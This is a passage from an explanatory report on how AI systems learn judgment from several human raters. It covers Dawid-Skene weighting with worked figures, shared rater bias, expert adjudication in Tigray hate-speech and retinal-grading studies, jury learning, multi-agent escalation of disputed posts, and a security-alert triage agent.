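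None of the studies above ran the whole test. The Glasgow study had eleven trainers and a set of patients with known outcomes, but no consultant rated those patients. The breast X-ray study compared the networks with their trainer and two other radiologists, but its final standard was agreement between at least two of the three radiologists, not a later diagnosis.

Outcomes are the hardest part to obtain. If every analyst closed the alerts about the 30 infected computers, nobody would know those computers were infected. A developer therefore needs someone to investigate a random sample of closed cases in depth. A quick second look by another analyst isn't enough, since that analyst may have the same habit.

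## Experiments that combine several raters

A system that learns from several people should pick up fewer of any one person's habits. Whether it also learns better judgment depends on why those people disagree. Combining their decisions cancels many independent errors but not the errors they share. If they disagree about what matters, the combined label may be a compromise that none of them would defend.

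### Weighting raters by accuracy

A majority vote, such as the one among the Glasgow consultants, gives careful and careless raters equal weight. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key and weights the votes accordingly:

1. Guess the correct label for each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates. A security analyst has two, the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless alerts escalated.
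3. Recalculate the probability of each label on each case, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose analysts A, B and C judge the same 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and each analyst is as accurate on attacks as on harmless alerts. All three agree on 47 alerts. B and C outvote A on 11, A and C outvote B on 21, and A and B outvote C on 21.

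If the majority is always right, A's error rate is 11% and B's and C's are 21% each. When B and C outvote A, the odds that A is right are (0.89 / 0.11) / (0.79 / 0.21)² = 0.57, or a probability of 36%. After the first round, B and C's answer is still the more likely one, but its probability is 64% instead of 100%, which changes the error rates in the next round.

| Round | A's error rate | B's and C's error rate | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
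|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 21% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 46% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Final | 5% | 30% | 78% |

The algorithm gives A the most weight because A agrees with each colleague on 68 alerts, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If errors are independent, the analyst whom the others match most often must be the most accurate. The final estimates imply that the majority vote is right on 89% of the alerts and the weighted vote on 95%. But the weighted vote is now identical to A's decisions, so the other two analysts' labels served only to identify A as the most accurate.

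### Shared errors and group differences

The result changes if errors aren't independent. Suppose A and B learned from the same supervisor and always decide alike, and both are right on 80% of alerts. C works independently and is right on 90%. Because A and B never disagree, the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100% and C's at 74%, which is how often C agrees with them. The weighted vote is right on 80% of alerts, so the team would do better to follow C.

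Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found signs of such shared tendencies among people who labeled Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers called 16.9% of the comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Women called 16.4% toxic, compared with 12.1% for men. Native speakers and women also labeled a larger share of comments as aggressive or as personal attacks.

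Liu and colleagues extended the weighting method to allow for this. Their version estimates an annotator's error rates partly from the annotator's age, gender, education and first language, which helps when someone has labeled only a few comments. They report that it recovers the true labels better than earlier methods.

The extension still assumes that each comment has one true label. That is reasonable if native speakers notice insults that other people miss. But if the groups tolerate different amounts of rudeness, there is no error to correct, and the algorithm will treat one group's standard as the correct one.

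### Discussion and adjudication

Raters can also settle disagreements by talking. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) describes a study of posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region of Ethiopia. Seven activists, journalists and former moderators labeled posts for hate speech and incitement, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. They disagreed on 71% of posts at first, and on 40% after five rounds of discussion.

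The experts labeled 340 posts and discussed each disputed post before choosing its final label, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. The 40% figure therefore probably describes their first labels on later posts. If so, the experts learned something in the meetings that they could apply to new posts.

A disagreement rate of 71% may also exaggerate how often two experts disagreed. If all seven experts labeled every post and one dissenter made a post disputed, two experts would have agreed on a little over 70% of posts at first and about 87% later.

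Some of the disagreement came from missing knowledge. To recognize "Clean the cockroaches" as genocidal, a reader has to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. One expert, who had been in Tigray during its communications blackout, didn't make the connection. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving such posts, saw it quickly. The experts also learned in discussion that "Woyane" means "revolutionary" to Tigrayans but refers to a political party for Eritreans.

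*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that 51% of the majority-vote labels differed from the ones the experts reached by discussion. There was no outside standard to show which labels were better.

### Adjudicated grades for eye disease

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied discussion among doctors who grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images separately on a five-level scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. An AI system and three ophthalmologists who didn't take part in the discussion graded the same images.

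By the specialists' consensus, 210 images showed at least moderate disease and 1,603 didn't. The counts below follow from the published results.

| | Diseased images found, out of 210 | False alarms, out of 1,603 |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist before discussion | 156 to 172 | 11 to 14 |
| Majority of the specialists before discussion | 185 | 10 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 176 | 31 |
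| AI system | 204 | 123 |

Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images and made it more severe on 97 of them. This may be because graders sometimes overlook signs of disease. A specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and found that the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. If one specialist points out such a bulge, the other two can look again and see it.

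The choice of reference label also affected which improvements to the AI system were visible. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper input images raised the system's ROC AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the reference was the consensus, but barely changed it when the reference was the majority vote. This is probably because sharper images helped the system find small lesions that the majority had missed, and those detections counted as mistakes when scored against the majority vote.

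Adjudication is slow, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 of their development images, about 0.2%. They used these images to choose the system's settings, not to train it. The final system did much better than an earlier one, but it also had more training data and a newer design, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from adjudication. Nobody checked the specialists' consensus against a more thorough eye examination, so it isn't an independent standard.

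### Does discussion produce conformity?

People may agree after a discussion because they learned something or because they gave in to a confident or senior colleague. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they instead discuss each case before voting and always adopt the first speaker's view, they will agree on every case but be right only 80% of the time.

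Both studies contain some evidence that the raters were not just conforming. The Tigray experts exchanged facts about language and history, and the eye specialists could point to lesions in the image. But Iyer reports that one Tigray annotator sometimes persuaded all the others, which could be due to expertise or force of personality.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans who classified controversial content in shared networks came to agree on most of it. Damon Centola, one of the researchers, says that such interaction can improve accuracy as well as agreement. For controversial content, though, accuracy depends on whose classification counts as correct.

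A second panel would help to separate the two explanations. If two panels discuss the same cases independently and reach the same labels, they are probably responding to something in the cases, though they could share a mistake. If each panel is unanimous but the two often contradict each other, the labels depend on who was on the panel. The NeurIPS committees also discussed their papers, and they still reached opposite decisions on 23% of them in 2021.

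### A separate model for each rater

A developer can model each rater separately and decide later whose judgment to use, instead of merging labels before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The system predicts how each rater would score a new comment, using the text and the rater's demographic groups and individual identity.

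The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

| What the model used | Average error for one annotator's rating |
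|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the annotator's identity | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual, so knowing a person's groups is a poor substitute for having that person's own ratings. Some of the improvement may come only from learning how strict each annotator is. A model that learned that one annotator rates everything a point higher would predict that annotator's ratings better without learning which comments the annotator objects to. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of learning.

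Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Reddit and the chat service Discord to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the resulting juries. On average, these changed 13.6% of the system's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 46.4% of the comments whose labels changed, compared with 37.2% of the rest.

These results show that the choice of jury matters, but they don't show that the moderators' juries made better decisions. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist system. A company could also blame an unpopular decision on a jury it picked itself. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* later found that perspectivist models tend to be least accurate for annotators who often disagree with the others, and those are the people a jury is supposed to represent.

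### Predicted disagreement as a reason to escalate

A system can also leave the disagreement unresolved and send the case to a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested a way to find posts that people would dispute. Five copies of a small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judged each post from different perspectives: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and following the law. Each copy chose to keep or remove the post and explained why.

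Another program measured how similar the five explanations were. Wawer and Chudziak counted the agents as agreeing if at least four made the same decision. They expected a conflict of values where agents gave similar reasons but made different decisions, because those agents seem to understand the post in the same way but weigh the considerations differently. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts that human annotators had rated for hate speech.

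| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most where Wawer and Chudziak expected. Under their theory, posts in the second row are also the best candidates for automatic decisions, but people disagreed about those more than about posts in the first row. With only 41 posts, that result is uncertain.

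The main test was to identify the quarter of posts on which human ratings varied most.

| Signal | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| How often one agent repeats its decision in ten tries | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| How evenly the five agents' votes split | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variety of meaning in ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the agents' reasons | 0.68 | 0.51 |
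| Decisions and reasons combined | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement about 200 other posts | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Escalating every post would give an F1 of 0.40, so the combined signal is useful but far from reliable. Its lead over the simpler signals is also modest, given that each ROC AUC is uncertain by about 0.04. Two other language models gave similar results. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions, so it depends on their different perspectives.

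One post that divided both the agents and the annotators began "These people have completely lost touch with reality". The harm and community agents wanted to remove it, while the free-expression and legal agents wanted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak note that their method can't show whether the annotators disagreed about values or couldn't tell who "these people" were. If they disagreed about values, a single reviewer would add another opinion without settling the question.

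No professional moderators took part, so it is unknown whether escalating these posts would lead to better decisions.

### Updating a shared standard

Combined labels go out of date when an organization changes its criteria. *REFINE* describes an AI agent that triages security alerts by following written instructions, which a language model drafts from analysts' past decisions. The aim is to turn different analysts' habits into one standard for the whole organization. To pass, a version of the instructions must lead the agent to escalate every alert in a set of 100 past alerts that the analysts escalated. The system then picks the passing version that leads the agent to close the largest number of harmless alerts. If no version passes, people do the triage.

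The system is designed to retrain on recent decisions if its accuracy drops or a spot check finds a threat among the alerts it closed. It discards the old cases so that it doesn't keep applying old criteria. The researchers tested it on 600 later alerts, 150 of each of four types. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy.

| Type of alert | Threats | Threats escalated | Harmless alerts closed |
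|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious program activity | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Possible password theft | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The third row shows how quickly a standard can become outdated. The agent's accuracy on alerts about password theft fell from 91% on the earlier alerts to 54% on the later ones. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared before, such as new security software. The agent mostly escalated alerts it didn't recognize, which wastes analysts' time but is safer than closing them. The tests cover only one round of learning, so they don't show how well relearning would fix the problem.

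A "threat" here is an alert that analysts escalated, so a standard learned this way can include their shared mistakes. *REFINE*'s example of changing criteria is a known sign of attack that analysts can dismiss once the network's outer defenses block it. One of Moosmann and colleagues' analysts used similar reasoning to dismiss a blocked connection that might have come from an infected computer.

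The method could also turn individual analysts' habits into rules. When analysts treat similar alerts differently, the language model is instructed to find a feature of the alerts that explains the difference. If the difference actually depends on which analyst was on duty, the model may invent a rule.

### Keeping one operator's standard

Sometimes one person's standard is the right one to learn. If an AI agent asks to read a user's private messages, the decision is that user's, whether or not other people would share theirs. Similarly, the founder of a small online community may have set stricter rules than most moderators would choose. A system trained on many moderators would enforce rules that are more typical but wrong for that community.

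A majority vote can also discard local knowledge. If six of seven annotators don't know what "cockroaches" means in the Tigray war, they outvote the one who does. The Dawid-Skene algorithm could make this worse by treating that annotator's unusual labels as errors and giving them less weight in future.

A single standard can also be more coherent than a majority vote. Suppose a security team should escalate an alert if the attack looks real and the computer is important, and otherwise close it. Analyst A thinks both are true, B thinks only the first is, and C thinks only the second is. Two of the three believe the attack is real and two believe the computer is important, so under the team's rule they should escalate. But B and C would each vote to close the alert. A system trained on the analysts' majority votes would learn decisions that conflict with what the majority believes about the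 attack and the computer.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is misleading. Respondents rated small groups of experts as the most legitimate, according to the press release *Public opinion on who should do content moderation* (2025). They rated large groups of ordinary people about as legitimate if the groups were politically balanced or nationally representative and had to meet a minimum standard of knowledge. These opinions don't show which groups decide well.

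The person with authority over a decision can also be wrong about the facts. For intensive care admissions, for example, a system could combine several doctors' estimates of a patient's chance of survival, checked against outcomes, and still apply the threshold set by the consultant responsible for the decision.
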